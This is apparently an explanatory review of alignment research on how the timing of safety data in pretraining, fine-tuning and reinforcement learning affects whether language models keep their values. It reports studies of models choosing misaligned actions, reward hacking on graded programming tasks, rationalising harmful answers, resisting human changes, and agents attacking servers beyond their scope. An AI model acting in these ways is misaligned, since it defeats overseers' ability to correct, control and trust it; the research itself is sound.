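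A later start also meant less safety material, since 480 billion tokens of training included it after the 20% start and 240 billion after the 60% start. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently produce a safer model, so amount alone can't explain the results. But a moderate amount might be best whenever it comes, which would also favour the middle starts. Every model that received the material kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the experiment compares longer with shorter exposure and doesn't test whether an early lesson lasts through a long stretch of pretraining without it. The reported spread comes from generating text five times, not from repeating the pretraining, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

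### Documents about well-behaved AI

For their main result, described at the start, Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining and midtraining. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the control, in tests where a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) called the model helpful, honest and harmless.

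The team also trained two models on such documents only late in training. One was trained on them only during midtraining. The other was trained on them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens that were half new documents and half replayed midtraining data. In the table, the figures after post-training come from tests with the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording used before post-training. The last column is each model's lead over the control after post-training divided by its lead before it.

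| When the model read the documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 41% | – |
| Throughout | 9% | 12% | 81% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 54% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 14% | 61% |

Before post-training, the documents had more effect the later they came. The models that received them late then lost more of that effect in post-training, which left the model trained on them throughout ahead. The remaining differences are small compared with the gap between these models and the control. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" instruction, the three models chose the misaligned action 9%, 14% and 9% of the time.

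Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents late gives most of the benefit. A developer who adds them at the end can try several versions on the same pretrained model, without repeating the full training run for each. One full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

The comparison can't show whether early exposure is more durable in itself, because the model trained on the documents throughout saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the late models saw 0.5 billion. Either the early start or the elevenfold difference in amount could explain why the first model kept more of its lead. Learning rate restarts may also have helped the late models. The rate restarted before midtraining and again before the extra billion tokens, so these models trained on the documents when each step could change them substantially.

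### Documents about misbehaving AI

The same team trained other models on documents in which AI systems took the misaligned action. Before post-training, a model trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose that action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the control. But after post-training, with the "helpful, honest and harmless" instruction, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the control.

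Late exposure did lasting harm. Models trained on the documents only in midtraining or afterwards reached 67% and 74% before post-training, and were still at 42% and 43% after it. Post-training did not reliably undo the effect of bad examples, and it worked much better on a model that had been trained on them from the beginning.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer idea of bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target. The model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text did poorly, which fits this explanation. But it does not explain why the misaligned choices of the model with early exposure had already dropped sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the share of its training text about misbehaving AI had not changed. The team found no obvious fault in their set-up that would account for the drop.

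Filtering had a smaller effect than adding good examples. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data, without adding anything, reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% before post-training. After post-training, the filtered model made misaligned choices 28% of the time with the same instruction, six percentage points below the control.

### How far the good examples carried

The documents about well-behaved AI closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 for each of 2,671 test questions. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, which were drawn from a textbook. Misaligned choices on these fell from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the model had not just memorised answers. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and about similar dangers, such as deception and seeking power.

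Stories with good characters had much less effect than the targeted documents. One variant used public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. Another placed a virtuous character in stories about many places and periods. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and models of this size may be unable to apply what they learn from a friendly companion to a decision about, say, avoiding shutdown. The targeted documents also changed broad personality scores only slightly. The model seems to have learned from them how an AI acts in a particular family of dilemmas, which is narrower than a good character.

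The team ran two further tests on the models after post-training. In the first, they trained the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels, with no sign of alignment elasticity, a tendency to slide back towards the behaviour learned in pretraining. In the second, the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This kind of narrow training can make a model misaligned in general, and it did so with every pretraining mixture, none of which consistently gave protection.

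With the documents, average scores on seven ability tests were two to four points lower. The team couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds, so some of this drop could be chance variation between training runs.

### The same reflections at two different times

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closest to changing only the timing. They took up Model Raising, a proposal that developers shape an assistant's values from the beginning of training. Their method is meant to give the model a persona, meaning a speaker whose values stay the same across situations, long before it learns to hold a conversation.

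The method started with a constitution of 35 short articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and preventing harm. Another language model read the opening part of a web document and wrote a brief first-person reflection on it in light of the constitution, citing any article that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were inserted at random points in 51 million documents, about a tenth of the total. A special marker preceded each reflection and later opened the assistant's turns in conversation.

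A classifier had flagged about half of this text as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of ordinary text. A stronger model checked samples of the flagged documents and rated most of them as less harmful than the classifier had. It confirmed fewer than 3% of those the classifier had put in the most severe category. The persona therefore commented mostly on harmless material.

The main comparison used models with three billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens:

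1. The early model read the documents with their reflections in place throughout pretraining.
2. The late model read the same documents in the same order, but without reflections, until midtraining.
3. In midtraining, the late model read the annotated documents again, this time with reflections. It practised predicting only the reflections, since it had already learned from the documents themselves.

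Both models therefore learned to predict the same text, including the same 2.7 billion tokens of reflections. A third model received the early treatment and then the late one, so it trained on every reflection twice. Two controls had no reflections, and one of them also learned nothing from the documents flagged as harmful. All five models then went through the same post-training.

The match is not perfect. The late model's midtraining took about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000, because each annotated document, however short, took up a whole training sequence. Its reflections also came in a concentrated block while the learning rate was falling to zero. Both models trained on this block lost a little general ability, which might have lowered the late model's scores slightly.

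### A lead that grew with scale

In one test, the model answered questions about the constitution without being shown the text. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. Three of the four options put pressure on people, for example by enrolling everyone unless they object, while the correct option gives residents the real figures and lets them decide. A second test used moral dilemmas from an existing collection that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The score is how often the model chooses an action labelled as risky, such as deception.

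Minder and colleagues ran the comparison at two scales. The table gives the early model's lead over the late one in percentage points:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Hardest questions on the constitution | About 7 | 14 |
| Resistance to attacks | None, or slightly behind | None, or slightly behind |

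The early model's lead on the full set of constitution questions was about the same at both scales. In the larger models, early reflections also changed which values ranked highest in the dilemmas. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the two models that had reflections from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest in the other three.

Two points are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also had more training text and about five times as many reflections. The smaller models may have been too weak to reveal a difference. On the constitution questions, where guessing scores 25%, the smaller control scored 26% and the smaller early model 37%, and a model's answers reveal little about its values if it barely understands the dilemmas. The growing lead is a reason to repeat the experiment on a still larger model, but it doesn't show how big the lead would be.

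The researchers also checked the dilemma test's risk labels and judged only 43% to be clearly correct, so they kept just the dilemmas with those labels. The models ranked in the same order when the discarded dilemmas were included.

In one category, dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human attempts to change it, the early models did worse than the ordinary control, which made the fewest risky choices. A model's values can therefore improve overall while its behaviour gets worse on a question that matters a great deal to anyone who expects to correct the model later.

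### Values that appeared only after post-training

Before post-training, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the control scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After post-training, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the early model's lead over the control grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. The early reflections had an effect that barely showed in the first tests but emerged with further training, much as practice brought out the adoptees' hidden knowledge of Korean consonants.

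The early model's advantage on the dilemmas depended on the kind of post-training. Minder and colleagues used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the persona's voice and cited the constitution. They call the effect persona binding, because it connects the assistant to the speaker in the model's pretraining data. When they used the same prompts with ordinary answers, the advantage did not appear. Varying the proportion of safety prompts from zero to 60% had little effect on either test of values.

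In another experiment, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The control, which had never seen these articles, never cited them. Something learned only in pretraining therefore carried over to the assistant, though citing a rule doesn't show that the model obeys it.

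Refusals followed a different pattern. All three models with reflections resisted attacks better than the controls, without refusing harmless requests more often, but the late model did at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues think that recent practice with reflections may strengthen the refusals a model learns in post-training.

Minder and colleagues then altered the finished models' internal signal linked to refusing, by suppressing it, or changed the format of the conversation. Refusals broke down in every model, but the two models with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. The researchers interpret this as a sign that values lie deeper than refusals. However, the tests also differ in that the refusal test uses text the model writes freely, while the values score depends on which of a few given options the model rates most likely.

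### Chemistry lessons, with and without reminders

Finally, Minder and colleagues trained each finished model on 60,000 examples from chemistry teaching material, once with the chemistry alone and once with 3,000 safety conversations from post-training mixed in (a 5% replay).

Training on chemistry alone made every model worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but models with early reflections still did better than the others. Early reflections did not clearly protect refusals. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. With replay, it stayed at about 2% for all the models, and most of the loss in values disappeared too. A small number of reminders helped the late model and the controls more than the timing of their pretraining did, and the early model also needed the reminders.

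Part of the apparent loss of values came from the test, because after chemistry training the models tended to answer in prose rather than with a single letter. The probability the early model gave to the four answer letters fell from 60% to 14%, and the control's fell from 86% to 12%. Under the original scoring, the early model would have got 40% of the constitution questions right, but it got about 56% when the researchers had it complete a sentence naming the best option.

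Training on the chemistry data never rewarded a model for acting against the constitution, so the result is about forgetting as a side effect of that training. Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding would survive reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies disagree about timing

The studies used different material, and only one matched the amount that early and late models saw:

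| | Sam and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Explained harms and refusals | Documents about AI behaviour | First-person reflections |
| More material for the early model? | Yes | Yes, 11 times as much | No |
| Main tests | Written replies to harmful requests | Choices between two actions | Choices between given options, and written replies |

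The studies disagree less when compared on the same kind of test. Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues as showing that earlier safety training produces more robust models, but the earliest start was not the safest in Sam and colleagues' results under standard sampling, or in Minder and colleagues' own attack tests. So for written replies to harmful requests, neither study found that a model under standard sampling has to encounter its values from the first token of pretraining.

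The strongest evidence for an early start comes from multiple-choice tests of values. These are practical for small models, which often hedge or refuse when they write freely about a dilemma. But the tests measure which option a model picks from a list, and a model that picks the honest option might not produce it unprompted. It is unclear whether the early lead of 19 points would appear in what a model writes or does.

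Tice and colleagues may have found late material nearly as good because their documents described the same sort of decision as their test questions, so half a billion tokens at the end were enough to teach the expected choice. Minder and colleagues used reflections that commented on web pages, and to do well on their dilemmas a model had to apply the values behind those comments to a different kind of situation. Starting early might help with that because the model learns its values alongside the whole range of other subjects. On this view, late training is enough for behaviour that a trainer can demonstrate directly, and early training matters more for situations that nobody foresaw. The textbook questions that Tice and colleagues held back don't test this well, because they were so similar to the others.

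The persona could matter too. Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems in the third person and then addressed the model as an AI, so the label in the documents already applied to it. The documents' advantage persisted even though post-training did not use their themes and dealt mostly with other kinds of safety. The reflections, by contrast, came from a speaker whom the model had to connect with the assistant during post-training, and their advantage on the dilemmas disappeared without matching conversations. In small-scale trials, Minder and colleagues found that third-person reflections worked little better than no reflections on the constitution questions, so results from one kind of material may not carry over to another.

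Model size is a weaker explanation. The early lead on the dilemmas was larger in the bigger of the two models that Minder and colleagues tried, but the late documents worked well in the largest model in the three studies, which had 6.9 billion weights.

Recency affects all of these comparisons. Late material has had less time to fade when testing begins, which could explain why Tice and colleagues' documents worked best when placed at the very end of pretraining, and why post-training then removed more of their effect. A study that tests its models straight after pretraining therefore tends to favour late material, while one that adds a long adaptive phase better tests whether early material lasts.

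A developer can train a model on the reflections both early and late, and the model trained this way combined the early model's advantage on values with the late model's resistance to attacks. But the early training takes more compute to revise. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the three-billion-weight model, and a developer who later changes the constitution has to write them again and repeat the pretraining. With a late start, training on the new reflections would need only another round of midtraining, which took about 1,900 GPU-hours.

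## Do values learned early survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and learning in use?

A developer who trains values into a model early needs them to survive later training. Companies fine-tune finished models for new jobs, train them further with reinforcement learning, and let them keep notes on their own work. This later learning can be unrelated to an early value, conflict with it or reinforce it, and how much of the value remains depends heavily on which of these happens.

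### A pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models show alignment elasticity, a tendency to return towards their pretraining behaviour. They explain this through data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a compression program can give short codes to the tokens that the model considers likely. The ideal code length is:

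bits = −log₂(probability of the token)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Training that improves a model's predictions therefore also shortens the code for its training text. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining, alignment training and later fine-tuning as three collections of text that one model has to compress together. Its capacity is limited, so it does best overall by fitting the largest collection well. When the third collection grows slightly, the model's fit to the other two changes, and the smaller one changes more:

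change for alignment data ÷ change for pretraining data ≈ constant × (amount of pretraining data ÷ amount of alignment data)

With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment training, the ratio in brackets is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so a pull that stretches the weaker spring by 10 centimetres stretches a spring 100 times stiffer by only a millimetre.

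The theorem does not account for the order of training. It describes a model trained on all three collections as one mixture, whereas a real trainer has usually stopped using the pretraining text before fine-tuning begins. The argument supports the claim that the largest phase persists, but not that the earliest one does. Ordinary pipelines can't separate the two claims, because pretraining is both the largest phase and the earliest. The theorem also applies whether or not the content is wanted, so it implies that a model that learned deceit from a trillion tokens would drift back to deceit.

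The first of two main experiments tested whether a model resists being moved away from pretraining. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved a copy after each third of the data, and collected each copy's answers to new questions. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.227 against 0.323, and the smallest was a negligible 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions used different answers, and an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict.

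In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. After the steep early fall, the decline slowed, which they interpret as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretraining behaviour. The early fall was steeper in larger models, up to seven billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

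The second stage trained the models to do the opposite of the first, so scores would fall in this experiment even without elasticity. Only the shape of the fall is evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Tice and colleagues saw no such pull when the later training was harmless.

### Why narrow lessons fade fastest

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on how much text the model saw in pretraining. A fine-tuning step raises the score of each token in proportion to how often the new data contain it, minus the probability the model already gives it. Training therefore pushes down whatever the model currently favours, unless the new data favour it too. Huang and colleagues call this push the rebound force and separate it from the driving force, which comes from the new data. In the simplest version of their theory:

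rebound force = −A × C₁ + (1 − A) × C₂

*A* is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. C₁ and C₂ are sums of squared token probabilities that measure how concentrated the aligned and misaligned answers are. Suppose *A* is 0.9 and misaligned answers start with any of ten words equally often, so C₂ is 0.1. If every aligned answer starts with the same word, C₁ is 1 and the force is −0.89. If aligned answers also start with any of ten words equally often, C₁ is 0.1 and the force is only −0.08. A model that has learned to refuse with one stock phrase should therefore lose this behavior more easily than one whose refusals vary.

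To test this, the researchers trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide mixture of styles. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The models all started equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when fine-tuned on Alpaca. The effect also applies to bad behaviour, as models trained to misbehave improved sharply within a few steps of training on harmless data.

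Another prediction is that training leaves a trace after the behaviour it taught has gone. Huang and colleagues gave models safety training of different lengths, reversed it until their scores were close to the original baseline, and then repeated it. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, although all of them started the last stage with similar scores. The adult adoptees who relearned Korean consonants showed a similar advantage. The effect was just as clear for misbehaviour, which returned quickly after benign training had seemed to remove it. The elasticity account doesn't predict this, because it describes a pull back towards pretraining, not a trace left by later training.

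The researchers could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that behaviour changed as the theory predicts. The theory covers fine-tuning on limited example data, not reinforcement learning.

### When later training ignores the value

By 2024, Xiangyu Qi and others had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless and the user means no harm. That finding still stands, but the damage now looks less inevitable. Replay prevented most of it when Minder and colleagues trained models on chemistry, and more varied safety data slowed it when Huang and colleagues used Alpaca.

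Concern for animals is the clearest case of a value fading under unrelated training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose this value because ordinary alignment training largely neglects it, so the effect of added data is easier to see. They trained one copy of a Llama model with eight billion weights on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as research proposals and policy memos, in which attention to animal welfare led to better results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then went through ordinary instruction training. To test the models, the researchers asked for advice on 26 situations, such as moving a colony of urban foxes, and had another AI model grade the replies.

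| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The document model kept 68% of its score but only about 1% of its lead over the other model. Most of the lead disappeared in the first 2,500 examples, when the document model's score dropped by 29 points. Both scores then rose, but the other model's rose faster, which removed almost all of the remaining lead.

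The second model had also learned concern for animals, so a lead of zero does not mean that the concern was lost. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this better with a control model trained on synthetic documents about urban density, made in the same way. After both models trained on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the animal model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, so some of the value had survived. They write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, which is true against the second model, and in the list of contributions that the gains survived, which is true against the urban-density control.

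Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded more than that of Tice and colleagues because they started from a model that could already follow instructions. But instruction training also greatly reduced compassion when they started from a base model, which has had no post-training. A more likely reason is that they used less material. Their documents came to about five million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used half a billion even for the models that got the documents late.

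Results are also mixed on whether a value survives reinforcement learning that ignores it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and others in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for ability. It also cites 2026 work by Korbak and others in which some effects of alignment midtraining disappeared during post-training for ability.

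### Values in ordinary training data

A model may still learn values from data that its trainer considers unrelated to them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. They used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. They fine-tuned four base models of three to eight billion weights, each on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

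WildChat and Alpaca both taught opinions, though neither dataset was designed to. In a Llama model with three billion weights, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The experiment shows how fast a model's stated opinions can move in the first phase after pretraining, but not how well a deliberately planted value would have held, because these base models had none. It also casts doubt on Alpaca as a neutral test of forgetting, which is how Huang and colleagues and Brazilek and Tidmarsh both used it.

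Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular datasets of preferences between answers, and report that this did little to change the opinions learned in fine-tuning. One method, however, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Most shifts were smaller, plausibly because, as the researchers found, the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style or length but take much the same position.

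To test that reason, they wrote about 9,500 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. The result now depended on the training method. With PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the model's opinions about immigration barely changed, though they changed more when the penalty was weaker. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it had rarely given such answers before. An early value can therefore look durable because the later method keeps the model close to its starting point, or because the later data contain nothing that opposes it.

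### When reward opposes the value

Khursheed and colleagues set up a direct conflict between values and reward. They first gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training, which teaches a model to follow a consistent character described in a written constitution. The constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two are useful for measuring the effect of training because the original model had neither preference. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules and on examples that followed them, then used reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that kept to the constitution. Afterwards, the model nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

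The researchers then rewarded the character-trained models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering reworded harmful requests, and trained the original model the same way as a control. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new reworded requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal, so character training had delayed the change but not prevented it.

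The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model whose constitution left out that rule resisted about as well. Constitutions that gave reasons for the rules did no better than one that only listed them.

Character training did change how the models broke the rule. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The rule still influenced the models' reasoning but no longer stopped them from giving harmful answers. A researcher who looked only for signs that the model remembered its constitution could mistakenly conclude that the value had survived.

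The second experiment used programming tasks on which a model could earn the reward by exploiting the way its work was graded, a form of cheating called reward hacking. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the programming exercises, and their honesty also held up better after the training on harmful requests. The models therefore lost more of the value in situations where the reward applied than in others.

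The original model had already finished pretraining and safety training before its character training began. The experiment therefore shows what happens to values learned before training on a reward that conflicts with them, but not whether they would have lasted longer if the model had learned them in pretraining. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with rules could be one factor in recent incidents, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

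Rewarding a model for cheating can also affect its behaviour beyond the task. Brazilek and Tidmarsh summarise a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which learning to hack rewards made a model misaligned more generally. After standard alignment training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Training on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character prevented the wider misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues, however, cite later work by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

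In some experiments, dispositions that researchers planted early have survived later safety training. But Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 result from Baines and others that a small share of conflicting examples in fine-tuning erased the effects of alignment midtraining.

### When later training reinforces the value

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether a small amount of reinforcement can keep a model's conduct good while it trains for ability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A control model trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same computing power. The model trained with the added conversations did better than the control on 44 of 53 independent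 tests of alignment, and its scores averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. The difference was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

The benefit extended well beyond the subject of the training. In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. This model scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.14 for the control.

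Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned a model that had received the beneficial multi-subject training, and a control, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The first model kept higher alignment scores and lost less than the control, so a better starting point does not fully explain its advantage. Tice and colleagues had found that documents in pretraining did not consistently protect models against similar fine-tuning. The two studies differ in their models, data and methods, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say more work is needed to find the source of the added resistance. But the comparison does not support the idea that a value learned early is automatically more durable than one the model practised recently.

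Early exposure and later reinforcement can also work together, as they do for specialist knowledge. If a developer mixes a small collection of chemistry texts or mathematical proofs into pretraining and then fine-tunes on the same collection, the model learns the subject better than one trained on it only during fine-tuning. It also forgets less of its general knowledge, because it has less left to learn. However, it is trained on the collection many more times, so the gain does not come from timing alone. If values behave similarly, an early phase would be most useful to a developer who plans to teach the same values again.

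Rewarding a model for following its values in one part of training does not cancel an opposing reward in another. Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some prompts while rewarding harmful answers on others. After 120 steps, the rate of harmful answers was 65%, lower than without the constitution reward but far above the starting rate. In the programming experiment, the constitution reward did not reduce cheating.

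### Learning in use

An agent can also change while it works. It may save notes about past tasks and read them before the next one, write and reuse software tools, or train on its own successful attempts. Each of these affects early values differently.

Notes that an agent saves while in use can change its behavior without changing its weights. Suppose a travel agent program has learned to ask customers before spending their money. It fails to ask once, the customer gives it the top rating, and it saves a note that people like quick bookings. It then reads that note with every later request, and may stop asking. If a tester examines the same model with an empty memory, the rule will seem intact. Saved tools have a similar effect, since a booking script without the confirmation step will skip it every time it runs, whatever the model has learned about asking first.

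When an agent trains on its best-rated attempts, the lapse becomes part of its weights. This amounts to reinforcement learning with the customers' ratings as the reward, so it can work against the early rule even if nobody intended it to. The experiments of Khursheed and colleagues are the closest guide to what would happen, although their rewards favoured rule-breaking far more consistently than customers' ratings would.

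A developer can delete a misleading note or a faulty script, but a change to the weights is harder to undo. Khursheed and colleagues tried showing their models the constitution again after the opposing training, and starting the models' reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. To measure how well a value persists in an agent that builds up memory and tools, a tester has to include them in the test and compare the agent with a copy of the same model that starts without them.

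## Should AI systems be raised in stages, as children are?

Model Raising, the proposal behind Minder and colleagues' experiments, goes much further than adding reflections to web pages. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose that developers rewrite a model's pretraining text as the experience of a single learner who encounters facts and values together, as a child does. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, also draws on parenting, but his proposal is about how much freedom people should give an AI system as it becomes more capable.

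### A training corpus written as a life

Aydin and colleagues regard the usual order of training, with abilities first and values later, as a historical accident. Early language models were so limited that developers concentrated on making them more capable. When safety became urgent, developers kept their training methods and added corrections afterwards. Aydin and colleagues think this leaves values as a surface coating that a clever prompt can get through, and they suggest five changes to pretraining:

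- The text would take a first-person view. *Moby Dick* would begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today. The model might then form one default character that can hold values, instead of a mixture of every author in the corpus.
- Facts would come as lived experience. A biography of a scientist who faked data would include the learner's thoughts on how one lie required more lies.
- The learner would take part in scripted conversations as a student, friend or relative. In one example, a grandfather explains that people return kindness, and the learner agrees.
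- The material would run from simple to complex. Definitions of honesty would come first, then historical cases of corruption, then dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
- The text would reflect the chosen values from the first token.

An existing language model would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues accept that this teacher would have the usual fragile values, but point out that nobody would be trying to subvert it while it worked. This addresses the worry about attackers, but the teacher could still make mistakes on its own, and the student would learn them.

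The essay makes a proposal but reports no experiments. Three of its five authors later worked with Minder and colleagues to test first-person reflections and an early start. That team kept the documents in their ordinary order and did not rewrite them as conversations, so its main experiments did not test ordered material or social interaction.

Teaching simple lessons first could backfire, as in Elman's "exclusive or" example. Suppose a model first learns that honesty means telling people what you know. That rule gives the wrong answer when the model later meets a journalist who has to conceal a source.

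Aydin and colleagues also expect early values to become so entangled with knowledge and skills that a model could not function without those values. Minder and colleagues' results don't show this, since suppressing the signal linked to refusing did not affect their models' general ability. The models trained on reflections lost the most resistance to attacks, though they also started with more. Minder and colleagues suggest a possible reason, the "alignment paradox", in which a model that represents harmful behaviour more clearly may give an attacker a clearer target. Only a tenth of the documents had reflections, so a complete rewrite of the training data might still bind values and skills more tightly.

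### Widening what a system may do

Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, rejects two common approaches to safety. Containment works on a toddler but fails as the child grows, and he expects it to fail faster with AI. Releasing systems openly lets many people find their errors, but finding errors does not give a system values. He proposes three stages instead:

1. In Conformity, a system with narrow abilities follows strict rules.
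2. In Consultation, people explain and negotiate as its abilities broaden.
3. In Collaboration, people treat it as a partner once it surpasses them in some fields.

Shah maps these stages onto the path from narrow to general AI and adds a nine-year plan. He says he is borrowing the structure of a relationship, and does not claim that an AI is a child, is conscious or has rights.

To illustrate why rules alone fail, he describes a military drone whose human operator could veto its attacks. In his account, the drone attacked the operator, and when its designers penalised that, it destroyed the operator's communication tower. Shah notes that accounts differ on whether this was a simulation or a thought experiment, so the story helps explain his worry but is weak evidence for it.

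Staging what a system may do is different from staging what it learns. Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its bills. At first the system can only draft payments, later it can make payments under £100, and later still larger ones. Its weights could stay the same throughout, because the limits are in the payment software. The company can restore an old limit in minutes, whereas changing what the system has learned takes more training.

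The company also needs to know when to lift a limit. If the system makes 300 small payments without an error, its error rate on such payments is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% it would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the payments are typical of later ones. It provides little evidence about payments of £10,000, which might involve different suppliers or attract fraud. Turchetta and colleagues' simulated Moon landers had the same problem when they left the narrow funnel they had trained in. Before a system is given more freedom, it therefore has to be tested, under supervision or in simulation, in the situations it will then meet.

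Greater ability alone does not justify lifting a limit, since a more capable system can do more damage. Parents face this problem too, but they have seen many children grow up and have some idea of what a responsible ten-year-old will be like at fifteen. Nobody has comparable experience of how an AI system's conduct changes as its abilities grow.

According to Shah, judges, regulators and personnel managers seldom ask about an AI takeover. They want to know when they can rely on a system's judgment and when to overrule it. They can usually set permissions but not decide how a model learns. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of a different book called *Raising AI*, by De Kai, makes a similar point about ordinary users. It objects that people who choose what an algorithm shows them are limiting harm from a system they can't alter, not acting as its parents. On this view, the real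 parents are the researchers who design the systems.

### The lever and the machinery

Before large language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued against the idea of raising an AI to be kind. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a science-fiction story in which a crew finds a lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids. The captain removes the lever and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. In reality, it would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky compares a loving upbringing to the lever and the child's evolved brain to the machinery.

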